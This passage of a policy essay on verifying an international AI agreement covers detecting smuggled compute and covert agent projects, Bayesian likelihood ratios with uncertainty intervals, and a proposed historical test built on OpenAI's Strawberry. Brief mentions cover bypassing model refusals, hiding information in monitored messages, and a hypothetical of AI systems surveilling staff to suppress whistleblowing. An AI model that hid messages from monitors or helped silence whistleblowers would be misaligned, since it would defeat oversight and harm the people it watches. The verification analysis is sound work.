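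Investigators and journalists had found evidence of about 45% of the smuggled compute if the median is right, and less than 20% if the top of the range is right. A model needs this kind of detection rate for its first stage, though this one depends on Epoch's own estimate of what went undetected. Detecting smuggled chips is also easier than finding a covert project, because a chip that entered China illegally may now be running in an ordinary commercial data centre.

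A small share of the world's compute can also be enough for a large covert project, because the total is so big. Rodriguez and Cox, discussing Plan A, say that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. If the total is 200 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% is about 2 million, four times what the covert project has in the scenario.

A commenter quotes a stricter target from the plan, 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute. The remaining 0.1% would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed the highest proposed training limit in about five months. The commenter wants similar figures for the plan's other assumptions, such as how often users can bypass a model's refusals and how much information a cheater could hide in monitored messages.

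In a November 2025 post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, answered the objection that members of an agreement would cheat. The post defended *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. A ban that long is a harder test of detection than Plan A. A covert project could finish before the ban ended if it needed 14 years, but probably not if it needed 60.

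MIRI mostly states its judgements in words, not numbers. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods, including surprise inspections, makes it "highly unlikely" that a violator who spreads training across many sites could keep the operation secret. That may be right, but one reader could take "highly unlikely" to mean a 2% chance and another 15%. Miller had to leave out many intelligence assessments because their wording was open to interpretation in the same way.

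### Three signs and a wide interval

An invented example shows how an analyst could use rough numbers. An AI firm has signed an agreement to declare its work on autonomous agents, and the analyst gives a 2% prior probability that it has an undeclared project. The analyst then learns that the firm's leased warehouse uses far more electricity than its declared purpose requires, which has a likelihood ratio of 5. The analyst also learns that the firm has hired specialists in training models for long tasks, with a ratio of 3, and that its researchers are publishing less, with a ratio of 1.2.

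If the signs are conditionally independent, their combined ratio is 5 × 3 × 1.2 = 18. The odds rise from 2:98 to 36:98, which is a probability of 27%.

But nobody has measured these ratios. Suppose specialists will say only that the first is between 2 and 10, the second between 1 and 6, and the third between 1 and 1.5. The combined ratio could then be anywhere from 2 to 90, and the probability from 4% to 65%.

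Whether this interval is useful depends on what the analyst has to decide. Suppose catching a real project does 50 times as much good as an unnecessary letter of inquiry does harm. Sending the letter is then justified at any probability above 2%, so the analyst should send it, because the whole interval is above 2%. If a false public accusation does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, an accusation is justified only above 75%, so the analyst should not make one. The interval leaves open only decisions whose threshold falls inside it, such as whether to demand an inspection that is justified above 20%.

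The analyst can also work out which ratio to investigate first.

| Ratio that specialists settle | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 65% |
| Electricity, at 5 | 9% | 48% |
| Hiring, at 3 | 11% | 48% |
| Publications, at 1.2 | 5% | 60% |

Studying hiring would help slightly more than studying electricity, even though electricity is the stronger sign, because the specialists are less sure about hiring. Studying publications would hardly help.

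Some comparisons hold across the whole interval. If a second firm with the same prior shows the first two signs, and the analyst knows nothing about its publications, the first firm is at least as suspicious as the second, whatever the true ratios are. The Imperial and AWE network gave a similar result for checking five devices instead of one.

The interval doesn't show which values are more likely, so its midpoint of about 35% has no special meaning. To get a likely range, the analyst has to add an assumption, such as that each ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, independently of the others. Under that assumption, there is an 80% chance that the answer is between 10% and 41%. This range is much easier to use, but the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption.

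The 2% prior is also a guess. If it could be anywhere between 0.5% and 5%, the interval widens to between 1% and 83%.

### A historical test for agents

Better ratios would have to come from cases. Nuclear modellers had very few cases and sometimes waited decades to learn the truth about them. AI developers have usually released or described their systems fairly soon after building them, so a tester could collect cases much faster.

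The test would use AI systems from 2024 to 2026 whose developers later disclosed that the systems had existed internally. For each system, the tester would gather the public evidence available at several earlier dates, perhaps twelve, six and three months before the disclosure. Analysts or a pathway model would then use the five stages in the previous section to estimate how far the developer had got at each date.

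Web pages about AI companies change constantly, so the tester would need archived copies of the evidence. Recording the signs as they appear would be better still. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) once built a prototype of such a record for Chinese AI research. This "watchboard" used data on people, institutions and research, and was meant to help analysts capture and perhaps forecast events.

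Hindsight is a problem with language models too, because their training data may include the outcome. The tester should therefore use a language model whose training data ended before the date of the evidence. Human analysts will remember the famous cases, so less famous developers would make better test cases.

The test also needs projects that never became agents, such as chatbots, image generators and abandoned AI models. These are harder to find because companies announce their successes more readily than their failures. Even if the model raised no false alarms on thirty such projects, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

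Analysts should give a probability for each stage being the furthest the developer had reached. Since the stages are in order, the score should penalise a distant miss more than a near one. The ranked probability score does this:

score = Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Fₖ is the probability the analyst gives to the developer being at stage k or earlier. Oₖ is 1 if the developer's true stage was k or earlier, and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0. Suppose the true stage is the third, and two analysts each give it 40%. One analyst puts the remaining 60% on the second stage and scores 0.36, while the other puts it on the fifth stage and scores 0.72. The logarithmic score that PNNL used for its bioforensics network would give both forecasts the same score.

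Finally, the model has to predict better than a simple rule. By 2026 the leading developers all sell agents, so the rule "every leading developer has reached the last stage" would usually be correct. The more useful test cases are smaller companies, and the leading developers as they were in 2024.

### An example from OpenAI

OpenAI's project Strawberry shows how one of these cases might work. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery called Q*, which could reportedly solve simple mathematical problems. In July 2024, Reuters described an internal document about Strawberry, a project to build models that could plan ahead, carry out long tasks and browse the web on their own to do research. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In February 2025, it released deep research,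 an agent that searches the web and writes reports.

A tester could freeze the evidence at the start of December 2023 and again at the start of August 2024. At the first date, analysts knew that OpenAI had a capable base model, and the Q* report was weak evidence of anything more. By the second date, the leaked document had given them a good reason to raise the probability of the third stage, training for long tasks.

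That answer is harder to score. The first version of o1 reasoned at length but didn't use tools such as a web browser, so it doesn't quite fit the third stage as defined in the previous section. Deep research does fit, but the tester would have to find out when OpenAI began training it. The tester should settle these definitions before anyone sees the forecasts, as with the end date of Pakistan's programme.

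The most informative evidence also came from leaks rather than from chips, buildings or electricity. The tester should therefore score the case a second time without the two Reuters reports. If the analysts' estimates then hardly changed between the two dates, the case would show that journalists can uncover a project, but not that a pathway model helps analysts detect one.

### Companies that were not hiding

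OpenAI was keeping Strawberry secret from its competitors, not from inspectors. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that companies like it had commercial reasons to reveal a good deal about their work, because their founders like building in public, well-known products attract staff, and investors want to see users and revenue.

A company hiding an agent project would behave differently from one that recruits openly. In the previous section, recruitment had a likelihood ratio of 4. If companies with undeclared projects hid most of their recruitment, so that outsiders noticed it no more often than at innocent firms, the ratio would fall to 1, but a test on companies that advertise jobs openly would still give 4.

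AI could also make secrets easier to keep. The same essay describes a hypothetical small group of researchers directing thousands of AI workers, with other AI systems watching the staff for signs of whistleblowing. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of leaking credible evidence in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 99% if 500 people know and 18% if 20 do.

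A leak might not convince anyone either. The essay points out that people could dismiss an employee's warning as more AI hype, and a commenter adds that a company could spread false rumours to make true ones less believable.

The test is therefore better at showing that a model is bad than that it is good. A model that can't place OpenAI in 2024 from public evidence is unlikely to place a company that is trying to mislead observers. If the model succeeds, the result is probably close to the best possible with public evidence. Inspectors under an agreement would also have chip logs, code and interviews, which the test can't cover because no outsider had them at the time.

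An exercise with a willing company could cover both gaps. The company would run several real projects, including some on agents, and try to disguise the agent projects from a team of inspectors. A referee who knew the truth would score the inspectors' probabilities. The company's staff might take more risks than a real violator because they wouldn't face the same penalties.
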